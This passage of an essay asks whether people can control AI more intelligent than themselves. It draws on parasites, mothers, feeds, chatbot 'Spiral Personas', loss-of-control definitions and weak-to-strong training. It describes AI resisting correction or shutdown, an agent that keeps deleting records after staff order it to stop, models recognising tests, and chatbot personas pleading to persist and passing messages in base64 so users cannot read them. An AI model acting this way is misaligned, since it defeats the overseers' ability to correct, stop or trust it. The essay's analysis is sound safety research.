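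Slavery depended on organised force. Slaveholders could call on armed patrols, courts and, if there was a revolt, the army. Patrols could stop enslaved people on the road however intelligent they were. Slaveholders still worried about what enslaved people might learn. In 1830 North Carolina made it a crime to teach them to read, which suggests that knowledge could threaten slaveholders' control.

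The system could still break down. In 1791 enslaved people revolted in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where they outnumbered white colonists by more than ten to one. They defeated several armies and in 1804 founded the independent state of Haiti. Burt's examples show that intelligence alone does not free people quickly when others have the weapons and are better organised. They give little evidence of how long force would work on someone who could out-plan the whole patrol.

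### Built-in care or built-in obedience

Hinton wants developers to build AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby, because he doubts that people will keep an employer's power over it. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying that an assistant "is someone you can fire", but "you can't fire your mother". If people can no longer dismiss a superintelligent system, they will need it to treat them well without that threat.

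Such a system might be able to rewrite its own program, including the part that makes it care. Hinton argues that it wouldn't want to. A mother offered a pill that would stop her from minding when her baby cries would refuse it, even though she would sleep better, because she cares about the baby now and can see what might happen to it. Rogelberg quotes Hinton as saying that most AI mothers would likewise keep the instinct "because they don't want us to die".

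This is a good reason to expect care to last once a system has it, but a mistaken goal would be just as likely to last. A system that cared only about people looking happy would have the same reason to refuse a change that made it care about their health.

LeCun responded that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of his own, which he calls objective-driven AI. In a post quoted by TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, he described systems that could act only to complete objectives people give them, within built-in guardrails. The two main guardrails are submission to people and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists simpler ones, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near them while holding a kitchen knife.

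The two proposals are less alike than LeCun suggests. People could tell LeCun's system to stop or to do something else, so they would keep as wide a range of control as a minister has over her economists. Hinton's AI mother might refuse people's instructions for their own good. A three-year-old whose mother puts her to bed at seven is well looked after but does not decide her bedtime. Hinton calls the relationship between mother and child a case of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent, but his proposal mainly offers people protection.

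The biggest objection to Hinton's idea is that nobody knows how to carry it out. In October 2026 he told the Telegraph that humanity would be "toast" unless AI systems really cared about people. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that researchers have no reliable way to ensure that a superintelligent system would care. An opinion piece on illuminem adds that maternal care in mammals depends on hormones such as prolactin and oxytocin, and on experiences such as pregnancy, so developers can't simply write compassion into a program. Adoptive parents love their children without having been pregnant with them, which weakens the point about pregnancy, but their brains still evolved to respond to babies.

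A mother also looks after only a few children, and often puts them ahead of other people's. An AI mother would look after billions of people, many of whom want incompatible things. And most mothers want their children to grow up and manage without them, but people would presumably always be less intelligent than the AI.

LeCun first defended his alternative by saying that evolution had given people drives to dominate and to submit, and that AI assistants would have the drive to submit. Critics quoted by Futurism objected that people had used similar claims to justify slavery and colonialism. LeCun replied that he did not believe in a natural hierarchy, only that human societies have hierarchies. His proposal doesn't depend on his claim about evolved drives, because engineers could try to build obedience into a machine even if no human were born with it.

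Hinton thinks that forcing systems to submit will not work once they are smarter than people. In LeCun's design, the system checks each plan against its guardrails before it acts, which is meant to avoid relying on trained good behaviour. A rule about how a robot moves its arm while holding a knife is fairly easy to check. But to check whether a plan is obedient, the system has to work out what people meant and which of them to obey when they disagree, and it would have to learn most of that from data. An obedient system is also only as safe as the person giving the orders, and if that person wants to hurt someone, submission and empathy will conflict.

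In the cases below, the weaker party can demand the most where the difference in intelligence is smallest.

| Case | Intelligence gap | What sustains the influence | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby and mother | Large at first, but it closes as the child grows | An evolved response to cries and faces, and the mother's love | The mother leaving, becoming too ill or exhausted to respond, or ceasing to care |
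| Pet and owner | Large and permanent | Affection, and sounds and looks that people find hard to ignore | The owner losing patience or giving the animal away |
| Leader and cleverer staff | Small | Pay, law, reputation, replaceability, force in the background and often shared aims | A better offer, deception that gets past every check, or staff taking over the leader's supports |
| Slaveholder and enslaved person | None in kind, and individuals differ in both directions | Armed force, law and restrictions on education | Escape, revolt, defeat in war or abolition |
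| Dictator and gifted prisoner | Small | Police, prisons and fear | The police or army no longer obeying |

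## Software without aims of its own that changes what people do

A program that picks the next video can keep a man watching until two in the morning, though it has no aims of its own. Babies, ministers and dictators all want something from the people they influence, so the program is closer than any leader to the mindless controller Withers had in mind. It also has an advantage over her virus, because it can respond within seconds to what one particular person does.

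### The orchid and the wasp

In a talk for Big Think, the American mathematician Eric Weinstein suggested that fairly stupid programs might outwit people before superintelligent ones do. He compared such programs to the mirror orchid, whose lower petal resembles a female wasp. A male wasp tries to mate with the petal and flies off carrying pollen, so the orchid doesn't need to use energy making nectar to attract him. Orchids that fool more males have more offspring, so over many generations the wasps' own eyes and brains select better and better imitations.

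Weinstein calls the software version "artificial out-telligence". Suppose someone writes a program that sends begging emails, makes copies of itself with slightly different wording, and rents computers to run the copies that bring in the most Bitcoin. After enough rounds of copying, the emails might become very moving, although nothing in the program understands pity. Weinstein thinks all the parts already exist, since programs can start other programs, change their own code and receive digital money.

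But copying alone would not be enough for programs to evolve. Most self-copying programs make exact copies, so selection has no variation to act on, and a random change to computer code usually breaks it. Someone would have to build in useful variation, as the writer of the begging program did. Weinstein sees no threat to human survival from such programs and thinks they might even serve as an early warning.

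The orchid changes what the wasp does, and natural selection has given the orchid a target, but it does badly on the other tests. Like the virus in a caterpillar, a single flower can't correct its own failures. The begging program would have the same weakness unless it tracked how each person replied and adjusted its next message. Social media companies already run software that tracks people in this way.

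### How a feed learns what someone will click

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person. On social media, it repeatedly predicts which posts a user is most likely to click on, shows her those posts, records what she does and updates its predictions.

In a very simple version, the system gives posts about cats a 0.10 chance of a click from her. After each post it moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards what happened, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0. If she clicks, the estimate becomes

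0.10 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.19

and if she ignores the next cat, it becomes

0.19 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.19) ≈ 0.17

Real systems use neural networks and far more information about her, but they learn from their errors in much the same way.

Such a system does well on most of the five tests when applied to her next click. It makes a difference, has clicks as its target and gets feedback on every post. It is also fairly robust, because its predictions adjust if she loses interest in cats and takes up running. Its range is narrow, since it can only choose among existing posts, and she can always put the phone down. Engineers also decide whether it should pursue clicks, replies or minutes of viewing, and they can change that target. Like a thermostat, the system therefore mostly serves whoever sets its target, which here is a company staffed by intelligent people.

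The system behind a feed measures what a user clicks on, but not what she believes. The feed might convince her that crime is rising, but the system would detect this only if she began to click on different things. It has no target for her beliefs, so it could not correct a change in them.

A system that learns to maximise clicks over months, rather than just the next click, might do better by changing the person who clicks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that such a system could learn to push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. Changing their beliefs would then be a means of getting more clicks. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company's system works like this, but they can test whether people's beliefs change.

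### Experiments with feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched a random sample of Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first, for three months. These users were less active and saw different political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change, according to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In a related experiment, researchers cut the amount of content 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, reports that this did not make people's attitudes less polarised or extreme, although many had predicted it would.

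Feeds may affect beliefs more than these results suggest. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a brief change to the feed leaves much of its earlier influence in place. Someone who followed dozens of accounts because the algorithm suggested them still follows them after the change, and that person's friends still share posts that the algorithm has shown them. A doctor would likewise learn little about what smoking does to the lungs by asking lifelong smokers to stop for a week.

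Gauthier and colleagues therefore tested switching feeds in both directions on X, formerly Twitter. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one.

Among people who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 would move someone in the middle of a group of a hundred people about five places to the right. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent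 of those who didn't. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party did not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these political views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Among users whose accounts they could check, 12 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8 per cent of those who did not switch. People see posts from the accounts they follow whether the algorithm is on or off, so the effect continues after it is switched off, much as mice stayed unafraid of cats after their bodies had cleared most of the *Toxoplasma*.

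People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways that affect how they react. They were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for this did not remove the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but other traits might explain part of it. For most participants, the researchers also relied solely on self-reports that they had stayed on the feed they were paid to use.

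It is unclear whether anyone intended the conservative shift. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts 3 per cent more common. Posts in the algorithmic feed were also more popular, with an average of 13,212 likes against 2,781 in the chronological feed. A system built only to hold people's attention could have produced the political difference, and so the change in opinion, as a by-product. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. If Musk or anyone else intended the shift, a person was using the software to influence people.

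Even the effect on engagement may vary over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a simulation, based on users' reposts, in which a chronological feed raised engagement in about a third of the months covered.

Researchers can change feelings more directly by choosing posts for that purpose. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find hostile political posts in the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers. For ten days they moved these posts up for some people and down for others. Seeing more of them made people feel about two points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing fewer made them feel about two points warmer. Hostile posts also made people sadder and angrier straight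 away.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a larger experiment with five alternative ways of ranking posts. Four aimed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to teach people more about the news. The researchers measured ten outcomes, including empathy between groups, support for political violence, mental health and engagement. If a platform surveyed its users like this every week and adjusted their feeds until they gave the answers its owner wanted, it would have the feedback on beliefs that ordinary feeds lack. The owner would then be the controller, and the degree of control would depend on whether the feeds could ever shift answers by twenty points instead of two.

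### Chatbots whose users spread them

A chatbot can write something new for each person, whereas a feed can only select what others have written. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes users who went to great lengths to spread chatbot personas, the characters that a language model plays in conversation. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts, and looked at a few other sites. She called the characters Spiral Personas because so many wrote about spirals.

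Lopez found almost no cases like this before January 2025, and then a sudden rise at the start of April. Nearly all of them were traced to OpenAI's ChatGPT, and probably to its GPT-4o model. The rise began before OpenAI released a notoriously flattering version later that month, so she suspects that an update on 27 March caused it.

In a typical case, a user announced in April that he had "awakened" his chatbot. In May he posted the chatbot's long statement about its own consciousness to several forums, and he began to post less about his earlier interests. By June he and the chatbot had a joint project. Many users posted "seeds", short prompts that get other chatbots to take on a similar persona, or kept "spores", longer files from which someone could restore a particular persona. Others started forums, campaigned for AI rights, or published manifestos, hoping future models would learn from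 them.

By July some users were posting only what their chatbots had written, and copying messages back and forth so that two chatbots could converse. In one exchange the chatbots switched to base64, a code that is hard to read without a converter, so the users probably no longer knew what they were passing on. The activity declined in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although users campaigned for its return and got it back within days.

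We can't tell how common Lopez's remarkable cases are, because she looked for accounts that fitted the pattern and does not say how many she found. She had few transcripts, so we usually can't tell whether the chatbot proposed a project or the user asked for one. She lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group, and people interested in mysticism, for example, may post more about their chatbots. She estimates that ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, so even 1,900 cases would be one user in 100,000.

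### Whether the text is the parasite

Lopez suspects that the persona, not the underlying model, acts like a parasite. In 2026 the AI researcher Raymond Douglas argued that the persona is only a symptom. He thinks the thing that spreads is a pattern of text that can persist in both models and people, as a virus can persist in more than one kind of host. If he is right, a persona's good manners don't guarantee safety, because it could express sincere affection for its user while the pattern behind it spreads in ways that harm her.

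Douglas used this idea to make predictions. Patterns that spread through forum posts should come to differ from those that spread through long relationships, because a post can exhaust its reader quickly but a companion has to keep its user interested. Features that help with copying, such as pleas to go on existing, should last, while decoration such as spirals should change. If companies train their models to avoid these personas, less obvious versions should appear within months. He said that if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

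Much depends on whether new cases come from copying. Suppose that GPT-4o starts 1,000 cases a month without any seed, and that each case leads to 0.2 others through seeds. Each month's new cases then lead to

1,000 / (1 − 0.2) = 1,250

cases in all, so four in five owe nothing to copying. With a reproduction number of only 0.2, the pattern would soon die out if OpenAI withdrew the model. Above 1, it would keep spreading without GPT-4o.

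Nobody has measured this number. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer GPT-5, and about half of them produced a similar persona, so copying is possible. But the moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk estimated in 2026 that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. This looks more like rabies in people, who catch it from dogs but almost never pass it on, than like a pandemic. However, some users may have moved to private groups, where the moderator would not see their posts.

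### What the users believed

The blogger nostalgebraist objected, in a comment on Lopez's post, that she had left out the users' reasons. Someone who mistakenly believes that a conscious being is trapped in a chatbot and needs help may well post strange messages on its behalf out of kindness. Nostalgebraist compared Lopez's account to a description of Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build churches, with no mention of what Christians believe.

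Another reader replied that claims of consciousness help a text spread whether or not they are true, so one can study the spread without studying the beliefs. Nostalgebraist answered that this explanation already relies on psychology. Such claims spread because people believe them and feel sorry for the supposed author, and nobody could predict which texts would spread without knowing that.

Lopez replied that an ant infected with *Ophiocordyceps* might feel happy and want to share the feeling, and the fungus would still be a parasite. She is right that good intentions don't make the result harmless. But an infected ant can't be persuaded to stop climbing. Lopez reports that users most often recovered when their chatbot told a lie too blatant to believe, which suggests they had been acting on what it told them. Persuasion therefore seems a better description than infection, at least for people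 who were not already seriously ill.

Persuasion can still be a means of control. A confidence trickster has a sum of money in mind, watches his victim's face and changes his story when she hesitates. A chatbot also adjusts what it writes to each reply, so it gets much richer feedback than a feed does, and it can draw people into a wider range of activities. But we lack good evidence that it has a target. A model trained to please its users might go along with a mystical conversation for the same reason it goes along with a request for a recipe. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* suggests that the chatbots are probably copying cultish language from their training data. It also reports that Lopez rejects the word "cult" because the chatbots do not coordinate and people organise themselves around the chatbots.

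Lopez thinks some personas may have aims and pursue them deliberately. If so, they might control their most devoted users, but they would not be mindless, so Withers could not use them in place of her virus.

### Losing control when nothing gains it

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let simple programs set their prices for the same book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, just below it, and the other set its own at 1.270589 times the first one's. Each full round therefore multiplied the prices by

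0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a book that starts at $100 costs more than $23 million after 52 rounds, and the real price did pass that amount. Each program had feedback about its competitor's price, but neither checked its own price against what a buyer would pay. Chin and colleagues cite the case as an example of two parties working at cross purposes. Both sellers lost control of their prices, and no one else gained it, nor did the programs.

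AI can cause similar losses by creating more work than people can handle. Chin and colleagues mention courts that have to deal with fake evidence, which takes little effort to produce and a lot to check, and scientific journals that receive large numbers of poor AI-written papers. If a journal can check 100 papers a month and monthly submissions rise from 100 to 200, it has 1,200 papers waiting after a year. In Ashby's terms, the journal faces more disturbances with no more responses. The editors lose control of what they publish, even if every paper came from a student who only wanted more publications.

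People can also lose skills. Chin and colleagues cite a study of four Polish clinics where doctors began using AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of unaided examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22 per cent afterwards, though other changes at the clinics might explain part of the fall. The payments company Klarna cut its staff after giving much of its customer service to chatbots, then admitted it had gone too far and began hiring again, which it could do because there were still people to hire.

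In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues, including Douglas, described how such losses might add up across a society, a process they called gradual disempowerment. Companies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over more of these roles, people's wishes will matter less. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less to fear from a general strike. Chin and colleagues summarise the end point as people being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

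AI can change what people do even if no AI system seeks power. A firm that keeps its staff may lose customers to one that replaces them with AI, so managers replace staff too, and each replacement can look sensible. The early farmers were in a similar position, because their villages had grown too large to go back to foraging. This kind of competition affects everyone and may be very hard to resist, but it has no target and doesn't correct course to reach one.

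The owners of AI companies could gain the control that others lose and become extremely powerful. That would be a more familiar problem, though owners who have to keep up with their competitors may not have much choice either. Governments can also change the incentives. Factory owners in nineteenth-century Britain profited from employing small children until Parliament restricted it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this remedy will weaken as governments depend less on their citizens. They therefore recommend measuring how much influence people still have, and strengthening it while people can still insist on it.

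## What the cases show about people controlling more capable AI

Kulveit and colleagues worry about people's influence over a whole society. Most AI policy deals with the narrower question of whether people can still steer or stop a particular AI system. Hinton doubts that people will be able to do this once AI systems are more intelligent than they are. Comparisons with viruses, babies and dictators can help assess his doubt only if it is clear what people would have to be able to do.

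### What it means to control an AI system

The European Union has a Code of Practice for companies that make general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. Companies can choose to follow it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the part on the gravest risks, lists loss of control as one of four such risks and describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to the European Commission, this part matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed there would be five to fifteen such companies.

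The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control more strictly. One or more AI systems must operate "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

Suppose a company gives an AI agent the job of tidying its customer records, and the agent begins deleting them. Staff tell it to stop, but it carries on until an engineer cuts off its access an hour later. The EU's wording covers this kind of failure, because the company could not reliably direct the agent for that hour, but under the International Report's definition the company did not lose control, because the engineer regained it quickly and easily.

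Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) noticed the same difference when they compared definitions, and proposed three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, like the deleted records. A "bounded" loss does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. A "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They fear that without such distinctions, people will raise the alarm over small failures and then stop believing in large ones. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy specialist who calls loss of control "poorly defined to date", and adds that a chatbot getting round one of its own safeguards would technically count.

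These definitions describe what people lose, but not how closely an AI system should follow orders while people still have control. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car does when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and pulls over where it is safe.
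- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command. It takes him to the gym, because it has concluded that exercise would do him good.

The passenger's orders matter less at each step, and by the last one he no longer decides anything. Yampolskiy thinks no point on this scale offers both control and safety. Literal obedience is dangerous because orders can be ambiguous or malicious, and people lose control if the system makes all the decisions.

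In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use the same scale but are less pessimistic about the middle of it. They define loss of control as a failure of implicit or aligned control, which happens when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what their system does. They argue that a system that robustly pursued what its developers intended would stay controllable, and that safeguards might be enough to control one that didn't.

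People can also lose control without any system resisting them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes active loss, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop overseeing it properly. Gradual disempowerment would be mostly passive. The paper's method comes from engineers who study accidents in safety-critical industries. Much like Ashby, they hold that an accident can happen even when every part works as its designers intended, as happened with the two booksellers' pricing programs.

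### What a parasite's kind of hold would be worth

The baculovirus would fail the EU's test completely. It gets a caterpillar to the top of a tree, but it can't send the caterpillar anywhere else, change the effect halfway up or stop the climb. It also has no place on Yampolskiy's scale, since it gives no commands and has no wishes for the caterpillar to guess. A baby does much better, because its mother hears a cry and works out what is wrong. This is close to aligned control, although she also decides many things the baby never asked for.

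If people could control an AI system only the way a parasite controls its host, they could build in one tendency but not adjust it afterwards. For example, developers might train a system to refuse questions about nerve gas so thoroughly that nobody could talk it into answering. That refusal would be useful, but it would not help anyone direct the system's other work, and nobody could relax it in time if a hospital needed advice on treating victims of a gas attack.

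A signal that always made a system stop would be far more valuable than any other narrow push, because people could use it to shut the system down even if they could do nothing else with it. Similarly, a fire alarm can empty a factory but can't be used to run one. The comparison with parasites is weaker here, because the system would have to stop when people chose, and they would first have to notice that something was wrong. Stopping isn't always safe either, as the car on the motorway shows.

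As Hinton points out, a system that pursues a goal also has a reason to keep itself running. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans discusses a possible exception, a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an AI system lets its owner control its off-switch. The system's interests match hers and she may know something it does not, so if she reaches for the switch, she probably has a good reason. Gans notes that this works only because the two have no conflict of interest, so it doesn't help with a system that has the wrong goal.

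### What one counterexample can refute

Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI: "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." Yudkowsky was replying to people who thought nobody could ever build a friendly AI, but the point also applies to Hinton's question. The baby would refute a claim that less intelligent beings never control more intelligent ones, but Hinton claims only that such cases are rare. Withers's virus would add at most one more case, which would not show that they are common.

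It is also unclear which hundred pairs to count. Many failed attempts at control would suggest that control is hard. But mice have never tried to control people, so the fact that they don't tells us almost nothing. Most of the pairs that make Hinton's examples look rare are like this. When people have tried to control others who were somewhat more intelligent, as ministers and dictators do, they have often succeeded for a long time.

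This leaves less evidence than Hinton suggests, but that isn't reassuring. No one has ever tried to control something far more intelligent than a human, and the lack of a test doesn't show that people could do it safely.

A third version of the claim is that less intelligent things do not end up in control without a great deal of special preparation. The cases support this version best. It took many generations of selection to produce the caterpillar's climb, and many more to produce a mother's response to crying. An employer needs contracts, courts and other people who want the job. If this version is right, people may be able to control more capable AI, but they should not expect to do so without a great deal of preparation.

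### Whether intelligence decides who controls whom

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more basic doubt in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). According to a popular argument, people control the fate of chimpanzees because people are more intelligent, so people should be wary of building something more intelligent still. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A lone human with no education or tools might well fare worse than a chimpanzee in many places. People owe much of their power to groups and to technology inherited from earlier generations, and even so their control over other species is limited.

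Carlsmith's most important objection is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process of building AI systems. He adds that this control may still not be good enough.

He thinks the worry remains even if the argument about chimpanzees fails. Like Hinton, he expects that agents that plan well will often find power useful, and that some might work against anyone who tried to stop them. In April 2021 he estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe in this way by 2070. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

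Gans also thinks superior ability is not enough to create a control problem. In his model, someone who switches on an AI system has a control problem only if the system's interests differ from hers, it wants more resources than she and everyone less powerful than her can supply, and it is more powerful than she is. Hinton's question leaves out the first condition. Enslaved people and prisoners had strong reasons to resist, while most mothers are glad to look after their babies, so a list that considers only intelligence mixes cases where interests conflict with cases where they largely agree.

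Gans considers an AI system that has the goal of making paperclips and can gain power only by building another system that specialises in gaining power. The new system would be stronger and have a different goal, so the paperclip maker would have the same trouble controlling it that people have controlling the paperclip maker. Gans shows that, under these assumptions, the paperclip maker would decide not to build it. If controlling something stronger is hard for everyone, that difficulty should restrain machines too. The argument fails if a system can improve itself directly or knows how to give its successor exactly its own goal.

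People already own a lot of software that is better than they are at some task. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets out the case that people will hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are better at them, and so lose control of the future. It also gives the main reply, that owning superior software does not usually seem to disempower anyone. For example, a driver who follows a satnav round a traffic jam still controls her car.

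That reply is strong for software whose results people can judge. The driver knows where she wanted to go and can see whether she has arrived. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, offers a harder case. An eight-year-old with no adult he can trust inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose among many adult applicants to run it until he grows up. Interviews and trial periods won't help him much, because a crook who is good at seeming honest will do as well in them as an honest person. The child has the legal power to hire and fire but lacks the feedback he needs to use it well.

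### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Five differences largely determine how far any of the earlier cases can serve as a precedent for AI.

| Case | Access to what drives behaviour | Time for trial and error | Breadth of the target | Whether the controlled party notices and adapts | Whom the outcome serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasites and animals | Chemical, usually from inside the body | Very many generations | Usually one behaviour | An individual animal does not understand what is happening | Usually the parasite |
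| Genes and brains | Genes help to build the reward circuits | Hundreds of millions of years | Many separate drives | People do, and use contraception | Often the person too, but the genes less than before |
| Babies and mothers | None, though evolution has prepared the mother | The same long evolution, plus a few months of practice | Food and comfort | She notices and usually doesn't mind | The baby |
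| Leaders and cleverer staff | Only pay, persuasion and punishment | Centuries of law and custom | Wide | Yes | The leader, if the checks work |
| People and AI | Developers can change any connection but understand few of them | Years, with many cheap tests | Almost anything people might ask for | Possibly, and more so as systems improve | Developers, users or the public, who may disagree |

The optimists' best point, in the first column, is that designers decide what an AI system's goals are. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who see this as a great advantage for people, though they concede that controlling a much more intelligent system might be nearly impossible if it were trying to escape. Tobias Baumann, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, says developers can choose an AI system's structure and goals, whereas a company can't choose the motives of the people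 it hires. Baumann put the chance that AI systems would do what their operators want at about 90 per cent, or 80 per cent once he allowed for the views of thoughtful people who disagreed. His estimate doesn't cover what the operators will want.

Carlsmith adds that people can edit and copy artificial systems far more easily than brains. An employer sees only once how his new bookkeeper behaves when she finds an unlocked safe. A developer, unlike any parasite or prime minister, can put identical copies of one model through the same temptation ten thousand times, changing a detail each time, and can go back to last week's version if this week's is worse.

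But people can have access to a mechanism without knowing what to change. Developers mostly adjust a network by rewarding results, so they can reward something other than what they intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but did not improve the answers. Contraception is a similar case, because evolution favored a desire for sex that led to children, and couples can now satisfy that desire without having them.

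Copying also has a drawback. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that even a perfectly safe AI program would not guarantee safety, because anyone who obtained a copy could remove its safety features and distribute the altered version too widely to recall. The argument assumes that someone obtains a copy and has the skill to change it, but one such person would be enough.

Pessimists can point to the second column. The baculovirus changes caterpillars so reliably because selection tried out countless variants, and failures didn't matter to anything except the variants that disappeared. Developers can run a great many tests too, but tests say surprisingly little about rare failures. If a system fails disastrously in one task out of every 1,000, the chance that it passes 3,000 independent tests without a single failure is

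0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A developer who sees 3,000 passes in a row can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but not that it is much lower. At a rate of one in 1,000, the system would fail about 1,000 times in a million tasks. That may be tolerable for restaurant bookings, but not if a single failure would put the system beyond anyone's control. Yampolskiy mentions the view that people will get only one chance at the hardest version of the problem, though they may get several at easier versions. How much the easier versions help depends on how similar they are to the hardest one. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, what developers learn from one should mostly apply to the next.

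The calculation also holds only if a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Hoover's caterpillars climbed in plastic bottles much as they would have climbed in trees, which is why the experiment was informative. AI systems may be different. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly identify test questions as tests. Uuk and colleagues are more sceptical. They rated the evidence as leaning slightly against this kind of awareness, because the soundest study they found suggested that models lack it and the others could not distinguish a model's knowledge of itself from memorised text about it. They considered only models released up to the middle of 2025, so the newest systems could well have more of this awareness.

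The behaviour people want from AI is also harder to specify than the behaviour a virus produces in a caterpillar. The caterpillar only has to end up high on a plant, which an observer can check at a glance. People want AI systems to write contracts, look after patients and run laboratories, and nobody can list in advance what would count as doing each of these well. This pushes developers towards what Yampolskiy calls aligned control, in which the system has to work out what people mean.

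Stix and colleagues recommend limiting what each AI system can do, by giving it only the permissions it needs for its task and checking what else it could do with each tool. A program that sorts invoices, for example, does not need permission to make payments. Such limits work like prison walls, but they also make a system less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to come under growing pressure to relax them.

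A being that notices it is being controlled may not resist, depending on what it wants. People hated Guinea worm and largely freed themselves from it once they understood it. A mother may know that evolution made her respond to crying and still get up, because she wants to comfort her baby. An AI system that understood its own training might also keep endorsing the goals it had acquired. Its understanding would do no harm if those were the goals its developers intended, but otherwise it would help the system resist correction in a way that a caterpillar cannot.

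A parasite's control over its host usually spreads because it helps the parasite, whatever it does to the host. People who build AI systems have no such guarantee that successful control will benefit them, and what benefits them may not benefit anyone else. Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can be in control while another has lost it. A company might fully control a system that its customers, or a whole country, could do nothing about.

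### A small model that trains a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of Hinton's question experimentally in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They asked how weak supervisors could control models much smarter than themselves. They had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a small language model in place of humans and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

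The experiment had three steps. The researchers first trained the small model on a task using correct answers, then had it label new examples, with all the mistakes a small model makes. Next they trained the large model on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect teaching. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

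PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of the answers right, the large model gets 90 per cent right with perfect teaching, and the student gets 80 per cent right after learning from the supervisor. Then

PGR = (80 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 20/30 ≈ 0.67

so flawed teaching has recovered two thirds of the gap. A student that merely copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would score zero.

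A strong model can outperform the weak model that teaches it because it already knows a great deal before the training starts. Similarly, a fluent French speaker given translation exercises and an answer key full of errors soon sees what the exercises are for, and gets many answers right where the key is wrong. The weak model only has to convey which task to do, and doesn't have to teach the strong model anything new.

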